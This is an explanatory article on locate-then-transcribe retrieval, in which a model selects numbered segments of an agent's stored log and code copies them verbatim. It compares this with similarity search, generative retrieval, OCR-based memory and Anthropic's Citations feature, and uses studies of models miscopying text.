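# Locate-then-transcribe retrieval: fetching an agent's stored text by index instead of generating it

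## How an agent stores past text and gets it back

Locate-then-transcribe retrieval recovers text from the records of an AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and reading their results. When the agent needs something from its past, a model picks the relevant numbered passages, and ordinary code copies them from storage. Because the model never writes the recovered text, it cannot misquote it, though it can still pick the wrong passage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-Memory*, call the method "locate-and-transcribe" and apply it to histories stored as images. The same two steps work on a plain text log.

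### Why agents keep records outside the model

A language model's context window is the text it can refer to while it produces a response. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, every tool result and the response. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives sizes of 200,000 or one million tokens depending on the model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million for a model released in September 2026. A request fails with an error if its input is longer than the window. Accuracy also drops as the token count grows, an effect known as "context rot". For long conversations, Anthropic mainly recommends compaction, in which the server summarizes the earlier parts and the conversation continues from the summary.

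Keeping everything and summarizing both hurt performance in *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that solve up to 40 tasks in one unbroken session. On software repair tasks, the researchers widened the window from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that a session could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history. All three models they tested did worse. GPT-5.4 ended 4.3 percentage points below its score on the same tasks run separately, Opus 4.6 ended 7.1 points below, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1 points. On a personal-assistant benchmark, they shrank the window to 32,000 tokens, which forced frequent summaries. Scores fell by between 2 and 12 points even on tasks run one at a time, and in long sessions two of the models produced more output than before because they had to regenerate material that the summaries had dropped. Froger and colleagues use these results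 to argue for training agents inside long sessions, not for any particular design of memory.

A wider window also doesn't provide storage that persists from one session to the next, selective retrieval from months of history, or controls such as deletion and access rights, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Developers therefore give agents a store outside the model for past messages, actions and tool results. Here, "agent memory" means that store. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "memory" more broadly, to also include what a model holds in its weights and in its temporary internal states.

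Such a store can help a good deal. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, access to persistent files improved its performance three times more than it improved the earlier Opus 4.8's. But those files held the model's own notes, so the result is evidence about memory in general, not about exact copying.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that most practical systems now keep recent material in the context window and older material in a store. This solves the space problem, but the system must then retrieve the right records. Retrieving the wrong ones distracts the model, and when the system misses a record it needs, the agent behaves as if it had never stored it.

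### The log, its segments and their indices

The simplest agent memory is a stored log, an unaltered text record of what happened. The log consists of segments, such as messages, tool results or paragraphs. Each segment has an index, which is the number or address that identifies it. To fetch a segment, a program looks up its index and copies the text unchanged, without using a model.

A short log from a travel agent program will serve as the example throughout:

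| Index | Kind of segment | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | Asks for the 07:40 to Leeds |
| 2 | Agent action | Searches trains |
| 3 | Tool result | Booked, seat 14C, reference QX7-19B |
| 4 | Agent message | Confirms |
| 5 | User message | Asks for a receipt |
| 6 | Tool result | 07:40 cancelled, rebooked on the 08:10, reference QX7-91B |

A retrieved segment can be hard to understand if the log is cut in the wrong place. Segment 4 is a bare confirmation, and it means little without segment 3, which shows what the agent confirmed. Copying segment 4 exactly doesn't restore that context. In *EnSIMem*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) group neighboring turns for as long as they concern the same person, event or goal. They argue that single turns can lose the context that explains a pronoun, while whole sessions bring in too much unrelated material. In *E-mem*, Wang, Lin and colleagues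 (2026) cut the history into long, overlapping windows, so that text near an edge keeps what came just before it.

### Three ways of getting text back

The most common technique is similarity search. A small model turns each stored chunk of text into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The same model then turns each question into a vector, and a program ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's and returns the top few. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes the classic arrangement as a vector store that the system queries once.

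Similarity search also returns exact text. It uses vectors to choose a chunk, then returns a copy of that chunk as stored. The standard retrieval system that Li and colleagues use as a baseline for OCR-Memory works this way on chunks of past text. In *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026), the search runs over a condensed version of each exchange but returns the original conversation. Similarity search over an original record therefore already guarantees against misquotation, and such a guarantee is new only in comparison with systems in which a model writes the recalled text. The guarantee also depends on what was stored. In the mainstream designs that *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes, a model first extracts facts from the dialogue, so the search returns an exact copy of the model's text rather than the original dialogue.

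Similarity search tends to struggle to choose between similar segments. Suppose the traveler asks, "What is my booking reference?" Segments 3 and 6 both contain a booking and a reference, so both will probably score well. The search compares each segment with the question separately, so it can't detect that segment 6 overrides segment 3. Li and colleagues argue more generally that a retrieved snippet can be on the right topic but logically irrelevant, especially when a task depends on cause and effect or on events far apart.

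In a second approach, free-form generative retrieval, a model reads part of the record along with the question, chooses the relevant evidence and writes it out token by token. E-mem, for example, gives each long segment of raw history to a small language model. A routing step combines vector similarity with keyword matching to activate the models whose segments seem relevant. Each activated model reads its segment and generates timestamped evidence, which a central model assembles into an answer. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Wang and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) of over 54%, 7.75% better than the strongest earlier system, while using less than a third as many tokens.

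Letting a model write is useful because it can resolve a pronoun, attach a date, or merge two distant remarks into one usable sentence. For the traveler, it might write that the 08:10 has replaced the 07:40, which no single segment before the last states. But the model predicts everything in that sentence, including each character of the reference, and no step in the procedure compares the result with the log.

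Storing text exactly does not remove this drawback if a model rewrites the text before it reaches the agent. In *ACM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) present an agent that decides when to compress its context. A model writes a summary, and the system saves the raw messages to disk under an identifier included in the summary. They call this lossless, which is accurate for the storage. To recall something, the agent gives an identifier and a question. A second model then reads the raw messages and returns the information relevant to the question, so the agent receives newly written text even though it used an index. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.0% to 63.5% with the tools alone and to 72.7% after training in their use. These scores measure correct final answers, not how often the recalled wording differed from the saved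 messages.

Locate-then-transcribe retrieval keeps the model for choosing and takes the writing away from it. Li and colleagues put this in simple notation in the OCR-Memory paper. Let *M* be the memory and *q* the question. A retrieval model produces a set of indices *S(q)*, and the evidence *E* that goes into the agent's prompt is

*E* = Fetch(*S(q)*, *M*).

For the traveler's question, the right set is {6}, and Fetch returns the text of segment 6. If the set has several members, Fetch joins their texts in a fixed format. The model only chooses *S(q)*. Six segments allow just 64 possible sets, including the empty one, and any text Fetch returns for them comes from the log. If the model chooses segment 9, which doesn't exist, the program can reject the request. This check would not catch a wrong character in a reference number that the model generated itself.

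Unlike similarity search, this method has a model judge which segments are relevant. A model that receives the question along with the numbered segments can take into account that a cancellation in segment 6 makes segment 3 out of date. It may fail to do so, and whether it chooses better than a vector comparison has to be tested. It also takes more computation, because a model has to process the candidates again for each question, whereas the segments' vectors need to be computed only once. A system can combine the two by using similarity search to draw up the list from which the model chooses.

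The index can be a description instead of a number. In EnSIMem, it is a small record of an entity and its properties, linked to the conversation turns that support it. Meng and colleagues call this an "address system", as opposed to a compressed substitute for the conversation. The system uses the record to find the original turns, and the agent answers from those turns.

The term "generative retrieval" can be confusing because in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, it often refers to a technique much closer to locating evidence than to writing it. The survey *From Matching to Generation* (2024) describes it as training a model to generate the identifiers of relevant documents directly. In *A Systematic Study of Semantic ID Spaces for Generative Information Retrieval* (2026), each document has a code of *M* tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size *V*. The model generates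 a code, and a lookup maps it back to its document.

A model can also generate a code that belongs to no document. According to *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (2026), the usual way to prevent this is constrained decoding, which blocks at each step every token that would break a rule, here that the code must exist. The search can still miss the right document if the first tokens of its code score poorly and it is dropped early. The main difference from the train example is that a generative retrieval model learns in training which identifiers go with which questions and stores this in its weights, while the model that picks segment 6 has the segments in its input. This is convenient when the log grows with every step the agent takes.

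### Exact text and needed text

Suppose the traveler is at the station and asks which reference to show on board. The answer is in segment 6.

A model that writes the evidence out might return "rebooked on the 08:10, reference QX7-918" when the reference in the log is QX7-91B. The event and the train are correct, and nothing about the line looks wrong. If the model had swapped the 9 and the 1 instead, it would have produced the old booking's reference, which is even harder to catch because it is real.

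If the model names index 6, the program copies that line exactly, including QX7-91B. Naming index 3 also produces an exact copy, including the seat number, but it is useless to the traveler because that booking no longer exists.

Three measures distinguish these outcomes. Retrieval faithfulness is the share of returned passages that match the stored text exactly. Relevance is whether the returned passages are the ones needed to answer the question. Answer faithfulness is whether the passages the agent received support its final answer.

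Researchers usually measure relevance by precision (the share of returned passages that the question needs), recall (the share of needed passages that were returned), or how high the needed passages rank. Recall@k, a common variant, uses only the first *k* results. Some studies define it as the share of needed passages found in those results, and others as the share of questions with at least one needed passage among them, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

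If a system returns segments 3 and 6 to the traveler, both copied exactly, its retrieval faithfulness is 100%, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%. If it returns only the garbled version of segment 6, its retrieval faithfulness is zero, even though the model selected the right segment. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in the OCR-Memory paper, where faithfulness measures whether the recovered text matches the stored text once the model has selected a segment, not whether the selection was good.

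A relevant passage may also not fully answer the question. Meng and colleagues give the example of asking what a woman's children like, when one stored episode mentions nature and another mentions dinosaurs. Both episodes are relevant, so a system that stops after finding one gives an incomplete answer.

The agent's answer can go wrong separately from retrieval. Given segment 6, the agent may still tell the traveler to show QX7-19B, perhaps because the old reference is elsewhere in its context. Retrieval was exact and relevant, but the answer is unfaithful to the retrieved text. If the agent is given only segment 3 and reports QX7-19B, retrieval faithfulness and answer faithfulness are both perfect, but the traveler still gets the wrong reference for the 08:10.

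## Why models miscopy text they are asked to reproduce

The garbled booking reference in the train example is hypothetical, but models do make this kind of mistake when they reproduce stored text. It can happen when the text is in the context window and the model only has to repeat it, or when a system stores text as an image and the model has to read it back.

### Exact copying by leading models

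In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to repeat text well within their context windows. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. The researchers ran the tests in mid-June 2026, with reasoning set to low for Gemini and switched off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

The first task was to repeat a string of only two symbols. The researchers built some strings recursively by placing a random symbol between two copies of a string, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. In other strings, about 95% of the symbols were *a* and the rest were *b*. Each symbol was a single token for the model. The researchers drew 50 strings from each of five length bands, which together covered 128 to 4,095 symbols.

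The second task is closer to an agent's work. The model received a comma-separated list of 200 to 500 readings from a simulated physical signal, such as a pendulum or a triangular wave, and had to write the same numbers as a Python list. The signals repeated every 2 to 10 readings. In both tasks, the researchers counted a copy as correct only if every symbol or number matched, ignoring differences in formatting.

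All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy dropped as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. Wen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, specifically to copy two-symbol strings, and it still made errors.

A further experiment varied repetition while keeping the length fixed. The researchers repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a probability of between 2% and 30%, with more flips making the string less regular. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks survived intact. Adding noise therefore made the strings easier for the models to copy, though a person would probably find the noisier strings harder.

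Length alone is much less of a problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, tested strings of up to 3,000 characters and found that leading models copy random letters almost flawlessly but often stop too early or too late when the text contains long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 *b*'s. It returned nothing in 112 of its 750 trials, and none of those 112 used random text.

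### How repetition misleads a model

One way to copy a string is to keep track of position, finding the fifth symbol of the original to write the fifth symbol of the copy. Another is to match context, finding where the last few symbols of the copy appear in the original and writing whatever comes next there. Wen and colleagues propose that language models mix the two methods and rely too heavily on context.

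Matching context works well unless short sequences repeat in the original, which can lead the model to the wrong place. Suppose the original is 0101101 and the model has copied the first four digits, 0101. The next digit should be 1, but the last two digits, 01, occur three times in the original. The first occurrence is followed by a 0, the second by a 1, and the third by the end of the string. A model that matches only two digits could therefore write a wrong digit, write the right one, or stop early. Matching four digits would identify the right place here, but in a string that repeats the same ten-symbol block a hundred times, even a much longer match would fit in dozens of places.

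Tracking position would avoid this, but it is difficult for a transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer produces each token by drawing on earlier tokens, and most current models use a scheme called rotary position embedding (RoPE) to represent how far back each one is. In a copying task, the right distance depends on the length of the string, so the model has to work it out for each string. To copy a 300-symbol string, it must look back about 300 places at every step, and for a 301-symbol string, one place more.

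Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer that represents position by relative distance, as RoPE does, can't correctly copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. They also proved that two layers are enough to copy long strings correctly by position. Large models have many more layers than that, so the researchers conclude that training leads these models away from this reliable method, even though their architecture allows it.

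Small models that the researchers trained from scratch fit this account. Models trained on random strings with evenly distributed symbols copied such strings perfectly but did badly on strings in which one symbol dominated. Models trained on those unbalanced strings did well up to 100 symbols, the longest they had seen in training, and failed beyond it. The researchers also examined which earlier tokens one small RoPE model drew on at each step. Some of its components drew on the markers at the start and end of the original, which would help track position, while others picked out similar nearby text. At the final step, the model drew partly on the correct symbol and partly on wrong symbols close to it. This is direct evidence only about a small model, so for GPT-5.5 and the others, the explanation rests on their pattern of errors.

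Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in six-layer RoPE models they trained mostly on repetitive strings. Near the longest training length, about 2,000 characters, the models copied 97% of random strings exactly, 81% of moderately repetitive ones and 26% of strings made of a single letter, although the last figure varied widely between training runs. The scoring was lenient because the researchers gave the model the correct text so far at every step, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones.

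Wen and colleagues propose a remedy, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number and starts a new row at each line break. If the original is on one line and the copy on another, each symbol is in the same column as its counterpart, however long the string is. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in two versions, one with 2D-RoPE and one ordinary, then fine-tuned both on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the 2D-RoPE version copied 92% of unbalanced strings correctly and the ordinary version copied none. At 8,000 tokens, the 2D-RoPE version copied 62% correctly. The two versions scored about the same on common-sense questions. This weakness may therefore be curable, but the change has to be made during training, so an agent developer who uses an existing model can't add it.

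### How closely agent logs resemble the test strings

Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings, so their accuracy figures don't show how often a model would miscopy an ordinary passage. Most messages between a user and an agent use varied words, and a few words are usually enough to identify one place in the conversation. In Guo and colleagues' tests, models copied random letters almost perfectly, which suggests that they can reliably repeat such passages, at least when they do little else first. Models can also miscopy after a long stretch of reasoning.

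Tool results are often repetitive. A program that checks a server every minute produces hundreds of lines with the same layout and mostly the same values. Test reports, file listings and tables of measurements have similar patterns, and the periodic readings in the Python-list task resemble a column from a sensor log. In the repetition experiment, the most regular strings followed a fixed pattern except for the 2% of symbols that the researchers had flipped. A log with ninety-nine successful checks and one failure has roughly that structure. The agent probably needs the line with the failed check, and a model that relies on matching context should be most likely to miscopy that line, because the lines around it all record successes. This is an inference, since exact-match scores don't show where in a string the copying error occurred. Timestamps and line numbers should help, because they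 make nearby text unique.

The train log has a small example of the same problem. A model copying segment 6 writes "reference QX7-", which occurs twice in the log, followed by 19B in segment 3 and by 91B in segment 6. Only segment 6 has the earlier words about rebooking on the 08:10, so a model that doesn't take them into account can continue with 19B, which belongs to the reference for the cancelled train.

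The long test strings also make failure look more common than it would be for a short reference. If a model copied half of all 1,000-symbol strings without a mistake and its errors were independent, it would make about one error per 1,440 symbols and copy a 12-symbol reference correctly more than 99% of the time. Real errors probably cluster where text repeats, so these figures are only rough. Even at that rate, an agent that copied 300 such references during a long job would get two or three wrong, and nothing would show which ones were wrong.

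### Reading text back from compressed images

Some systems store text as images to save space in the context window. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) presents a model from the company DeepSeek designed to test how far this can go. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into text. The model's encoder turns a picture of a page into a small number of vision tokens, which are numerical summaries of the image's contents. Its other part, a language model with three billion parameters, writes out the text from these tokens. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of vision tokens.

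In Tiny mode, the model shrinks the page to 512 by 512 pixels and uses 64 vision tokens. Small mode uses 100 tokens, and Base uses 256. Wei and colleagues tested Tiny and Small on 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 tokens each. They report a precision of about 97% at compression ratios below 10 and about 60% near 20. In Tiny mode, precision was 96.5% on the shortest pages and 59.1% on the longest, although the longest group had only four pages. They think true accuracy is somewhat higher, because the test counted some formatting differences as errors.

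Wei and colleagues also suggest using the method for an agent's or chatbot's history. A system would turn older rounds of dialogue into images and then shrink the images further as they aged, so that old text took up fewer tokens and gradually blurred. They compare this to human forgetting. The blurring might be acceptable for the gist of a conversation, but a booking reference would become less reliable with age even though the system still appeared to have it.

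Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, asked how much of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy comes from the image and how much from the language model's knowledge of which words usually go together. They made new images of the text from 112 English pages in the same collection, first with the text unchanged and then with it altered. In one version they replaced important words with absurd ones that looked similar, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In others they chose 10% of the words and either swapped two letters in each or shuffled all the letters. In the last version they replaced all the text with "words" of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed upper and lower case.

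Average precision was as follows:

| Text in the image | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.00% | 95.23% | 97.93% |
| Absurd replacement words | 76.75% | 91.56% | 97.31% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.11% | 88.07% | 93.75% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.70% | 86.55% | 93.99% |
| Random letters throughout | 19.84% | 42.12% | 61.70% |

With more vision tokens, absurd words did almost no harm. In Tiny mode, damaging 10% of the words lowered precision by about 10 or 11 points, roughly what one would expect if the model misread most of the damaged words and few others.

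On one page, the researchers changed the name of a publication from "Speaker" to "Squeaker", and DeepSeek-OCR read it as "Square". In the same sentence, it turned "rebound" into "rebroadcast". Where the page had "ayreadl", the model wrote "already", and where it had "eepetadr", a shuffled form of "repeated", it wrote "expected". Correcting "ayreadl" helps if the aim is readable text, but all four are errors if the aim is to recover what was on the page. A spelling check would accept them all because each is a normal English word.

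Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the model's reported accuracy in compressed modes comes from its language model inventing text rather than from recognizing it. Their results don't fully support this, because some of the fall to 20% reflects a harder task. Random letters are harder to compress than English because no part of the text helps to predict another, and they normally break into more tokens per page. Mixed case also adds pairs such as *C* and *c* that look alike at low resolution. PaddleOCR-v5, an older kind of system that separates recognizing characters from interpreting language, scored 89.5% on the random text and 94.4% on the unchanged text. The letters were therefore legible on the original page, but they may not have stayed legible after Tiny mode shrank it.

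The weakness also varies among models that go straight from image to text. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a general model far larger than DeepSeek-OCR, dropped from 98.7% on ordinary text to 56.8% on random text. The 3-billion-parameter MonkeyOCR dropped only from 97.4% to 80.0%.

These results are compatible with DeepSeek's figures. On the original page images, Liang and colleagues measured 83.9% in Tiny mode and 93.9% in Small, close to what Wei and colleagues had found. The 97% figure applies to ordinary documents, where knowing the language helps, and doesn't carry over to text that the language model can't predict.

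### Why identifiers and error codes are the hardest case

Readers can repair ordinary prose because it is redundant, but identifiers, error codes, file paths and amounts of money have little or no redundancy. If a blurred image shows "the train has been canc_lled", the missing letter is obvious, but the missing character in "QX7-9_B" could be any letter or digit and can be read only from the image.

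A model's knowledge of the language can also make its copy less accurate. The model changed "Squeaker" to "Square" because "Square" was the more likely word. With an error code, the more likely reading may be another valid code, such as a web server's 503 in place of 502, which indicates a different problem. Repetition in a log can have the same effect, since the model may favor a reference that appears several times over a similar one that appears once.

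Liang and colleagues didn't test code, formulas or dense tables extensively, so this remains an inference from random letters and altered words. Another of their experiments supports it, though. They put increasingly long stretches of a story into a single image and had DeepSeek-OCR read it in Base mode. At 2,500 tokens, a compression ratio of just under 10, they describe the output as almost perfect. But in the sentence they print, the model changed the character Lin Mian to Lin Man and Xingfu Road to Yingxiu Road. It kept the ordinary words, apart from adding that the bookstore was second-hand. At 3,000 tokens it invented half a sentence, and by 8,500 it produced no meaningful text.

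Even at an average precision of 97%, about 20 tokens on a 650-token page are wrong. These errors are likely to fall disproportionately on names, codes and numbers, where they matter most to an agent.

### Naming the segment instead

A model repeating a list of 500 readings has to produce more than a thousand tokens and get every one right. If it only names the segment that holds the list, it needs a token or two, however long and repetitive the list is, and has no text to miscopy. The same applies to a history stored as images, if the system also keeps the original text. The model may be unable to read the booking reference on a page but still recognize the message about the rebooked train. Li and colleagues test this difference by comparing OCR-Memory with a variant that writes the text out.

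Numbering the segments also removes some of the ambiguity that repetition creates. Segments 3 and 6 of the train log have similar wording but different labels, so the model can refer to one without reproducing any of the text they share, although it still has to tell them apart.

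## Pointing instead of quoting in question answering and in Anthropic's Citations feature

Years before OCR-Memory, researchers trained question-answering models to point to text in the passage or document that came with the question, instead of generating the text.

### Answers as positions in a passage

In extractive question answering, the answer has to be a piece of a given passage. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) defines the task as predicting the indices where the answer starts and ends. A program can then copy the words between them.

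Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, compared two ways of pointing. They used SQuAD, a collection of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. One paragraph covers Nikola Tesla's school years, and one of its questions asks what language the classes were in. A "sequence" model pointed to each word of the answer in turn until it chose to stop. A "boundary" model pointed only to the first word, at position *s*, and the last, at position *e*. It gave each possible answer the probability

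*p*(*s*, *e*) = *p*(*s*) × *p*(*e* | *s*),

where both factors also depend on the question and the passage.

The sequence model could use only words from the passage, but it could skip or reorder them, so its answer wasn't necessarily a quotation. The boundary model's answer was an unbroken piece of the passage. It was also more accurate, exactly matching a reference answer on 61.1% of the development questions, compared with 54.4% for the sequence model. Its other answers were also copied exactly from the passage, but they were the wrong words, or included too many or too few.

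A model that writes its answer can produce words that are nowhere in the source. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, trained a model with 406 million parameters to read 100 retrieved passages per question and write a short answer. On the test questions of the Natural Questions dataset, 6.2% of its answers appeared in none of the 100 passages, compared with 11.2% on another dataset, TriviaQA. In one case the passage contained "turbo-electric transmission" and the model wrote "guitar-electric transmission". Asked how many Cracker Barrel restaurants there are in the United States, it answered 639, a figure from its training data, although the passage contained the newer figure of 645.

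Xu and colleagues also extracted quotations from the same kind of model. They started the quotation at the position in the passages that the model drew on most while writing the first token of its answer, and ended it at the position the model drew on most for the last token. After extra training on where answers start and end, the model scored 50.0% on Natural Questions with extracted answers, slightly below the 53.4% it scored with written ones.

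Combining the two removed that disadvantage. The researchers kept the written answer if it appeared in the passages and otherwise used the extracted one. On questions whose passages contained a correct answer, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 59.6% on Natural Questions and from 80.0% to 80.5% on TriviaQA. Deleting the written answers that weren't in the passages, without replacing them, lowered the TriviaQA score by 3.4 points, so a fair number of them had been correct.

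### Generating sentence numbers

In *Adapting Pre-trained Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, Mallick, Nayak and Bhattacharya (2023) proposed having a generative model output index numbers instead of the answer's text. They put a number before each sentence of the source and trained BART, the model family Xu and colleagues had used, to output the numbers of the sentences that answer the question. For short answers, they numbered individual tokens instead.

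They tried two formats. One of their example questions is what happens during a clinical trial for arthritis treatment, and the answer consists of sentences 1, 4, 5 and 7. In the first format, the model lists every index: 1 4 5 7. In the second, it gives the first and last index of each unbroken span: 1 1, 4 5, 7 7. The second format is shorter when an answer covers many consecutive sentences, but here it is longer.

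The model is not constrained to generate valid indices, so a program cleans up its output. For the list format, it sorts the numbers and removes any that are out of range. For the span format, it drops an unpaired final number, removes spans that are out of range or end before they start, and merges spans that overlap. Fewer than 1% of the generated indices were invalid.

The researchers compared both formats with a BART model of the same size that they had trained to write the answer out. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

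| Dataset | Numbered units | Writing the text | List of indices | First and last indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASHQA (health) | Sentences | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| WikiQA | Sentences | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| BioASQ 7b (biomedicine) | Tokens | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BioASQ 8b (biomedicine) | Tokens | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MultiSpanQA (partial matches) | Tokens | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

These scores measure relevance. On four of the datasets, a model that wrote indices was much better at choosing the right text than one that wrote the text itself, but on MultiSpanQA writing indices made no real difference. On MASHQA, most of the gap was in recall, which was 0.32 for the model that wrote text and about 0.7 for the others. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. To score written answers on the sentence datasets, the researchers had to match them to source sentences by counting shared tokens,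 which can link an answer to the wrong sentence or miss one.

The test was also easier than searching a long record. BART accepted at most 1,024 tokens, so the researchers shortened each source to a passage around the correct answer. On MASHQA, this removed about 67% of the sentences.

Without the inserted numbers, the larger BART model's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.36 on WikiQA and from 0.52 to 0.06 on BioASQ 7b. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that models can't reliably count positions in their input, so an index is only an informed guess unless it is written in the text. Quoting risks miscopying, and a quoted phrase that occurs several times doesn't identify which occurrence it refers to. Constrained decoding can prevent miscopying but doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

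Semin and colleagues found that, for tasks such as marking names and grammatical errors, the most reliable method was to have the model copy the whole text and put tags around the relevant words. This is evidence against using pointing for small spans, where the index must identify an exact character. It is less relevant to an agent's log, where the numbered units are whole messages and copying everything would make the model generate the text that pointing lets it skip.

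Mallick and colleagues had to train a model to make the method work. Flan-T5, without training for the task, failed to produce usable indices when given eight examples. By 2024, GPT-4o could cite numbered sentences after seeing one example. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark in which models answer questions about long documents and cite sentences for each statement. GPT-4o's citation F1 was 65.6 out of 100, compared with 19.7 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

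Chuang and colleagues then trained a small model to choose better sentences. For each statement *r* in an answer, the model proposed up to ten sets of sentence numbers. If *C* is the whole document and *E* the cited sentences, the score of a set was

log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

The score is high if the model would probably write the same statement from the cited sentences alone, and probably wouldn't write it without them. Using these scores for training and for selecting the final citations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1. This didn't require people to label the correct sentences.

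### Deterministic quoting

In April 2024, Matt Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* described the same pattern as a design for chatbots that answer from documents. Yeung works at Invetech, which designs medical devices, and wanted quotations that a doctor or pharmacist could rely on. The design requires that text shown as a quotation has never passed through a language model. VerbatimRAG, a question-answering system, uses the same principle.

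In Yeung's basic version, each chunk of a document has a unique reference, such as its title and section number. The model receives the relevant chunks with their references and writes an answer that includes quotations, each labeled with its reference. A program then discards the quoted words, looks up each reference, and inserts the stored text in a blue box. If a reference doesn't exist, the program treats the quotation as invalid.

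Yeung tested this on 60 questions from a private dataset. None of the text in the blue boxes was altered, because the design prevents changes to it. The quotation was relevant for 92% of questions, compared with 90% for an ordinary system, a difference of about one question. Invented material in the model's own prose fell from 12% to 2%. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the method improves the prose.

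### How Anthropic's Citations feature works

Anthropic launched its Citations feature for developers in January 2025. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it as taking over the difficult parts of Yeung's method. A developer sends one or more documents with a question, and Claude returns an answer with quotations attached to its statements.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, the system first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Developers can also supply their own blocks, which the system leaves as they are. Claude then writes its answer and marks its citations in a standardized format. Software converts each mark into a location and extracts the text there. Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output.

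The documentation has a small example with the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The part of the response about grass has these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| text | the grass is green | Claude's own statement |
| type | char_location | The location is a range of characters |
| cited_text | The grass is green. | The text extracted from the document |
| document_index | 0 | The first document, since counting starts at 0 |
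| document_title | Example Document | The document's title |
| start_char_index | 0 | The position of the first character |
| end_char_index | 20 | The position just after the last character |

The sentence has 19 characters, and the range also covers the space after it. The next sentence runs from 20 to 36. For PDFs, the location is a range of pages, and for developers' own blocks it is a range of block numbers.

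Anthropic recommends custom blocks for transcripts, and they would suit an agent's log. If a developer sent the train log as six blocks, a citation of segment 6 would have a start_block_index of 5 and an end_block_index of 6, and its cited_text would contain QX7-91B exactly as stored. But the whole log would have to be in the request, so Citations can't replace searching a store too large for the context window. It also can't cite images, so it wouldn't work for a history stored only as images.

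### A valid pointer and a supported statement

In May 2026, Anthropic guaranteed in its documentation that citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, because software extracts the cited text. It had removed that sentence by November, but the documentation still describes the same process. The quotation exactly matches the text the system received, so if software garbles a table while extracting text from a PDF, the citation will reproduce the garbled version.

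Citations doesn't guarantee that a statement has a citation or that the cited passage supports it. Anthropic tells developers who extract data to check that each value has a citation. At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most developers' own systems. It also quoted a customer, Endex, whose "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many quotations had been wrong.

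Chuang and colleagues independently tested Citations on LongBench-Cite, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o graded how fully the cited text supported each statement (recall) and whether each cited passage was relevant to it (precision). Across five datasets, precision ranged from 81.7 to 99.7 and recall from 61.2 to 88.5. The cited passages were mostly relevant, but they often didn't support everything in the statement. Newer models may do better. Citations also split Chinese text badly, which produced citations of about 800 tokens each. These were valid but not much help to a reader, so the researchers split the text themselves before running the test.

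A model that must quote exactly also has to find the right passage within a document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) forced the small model Qwen3-8B to quote word for word. On a set of expert questions, it scored 65.8 for citing the right documents but only 27.2 for quoting the right passages in them.

Claude's own prose has no guarantee either. In the response Willison printed, the cited text is an exact extract about how many organizations have models that outrank the original GPT-4. Claude restates the numbers correctly in the sentence beside it, but had to generate them again. In Anthropic's instructions for extracting data, each value comes from Claude's text, not from the quotation. A developer who needs an exact booking reference should therefore copy it from cited_text, or at least check that it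 occurs there.

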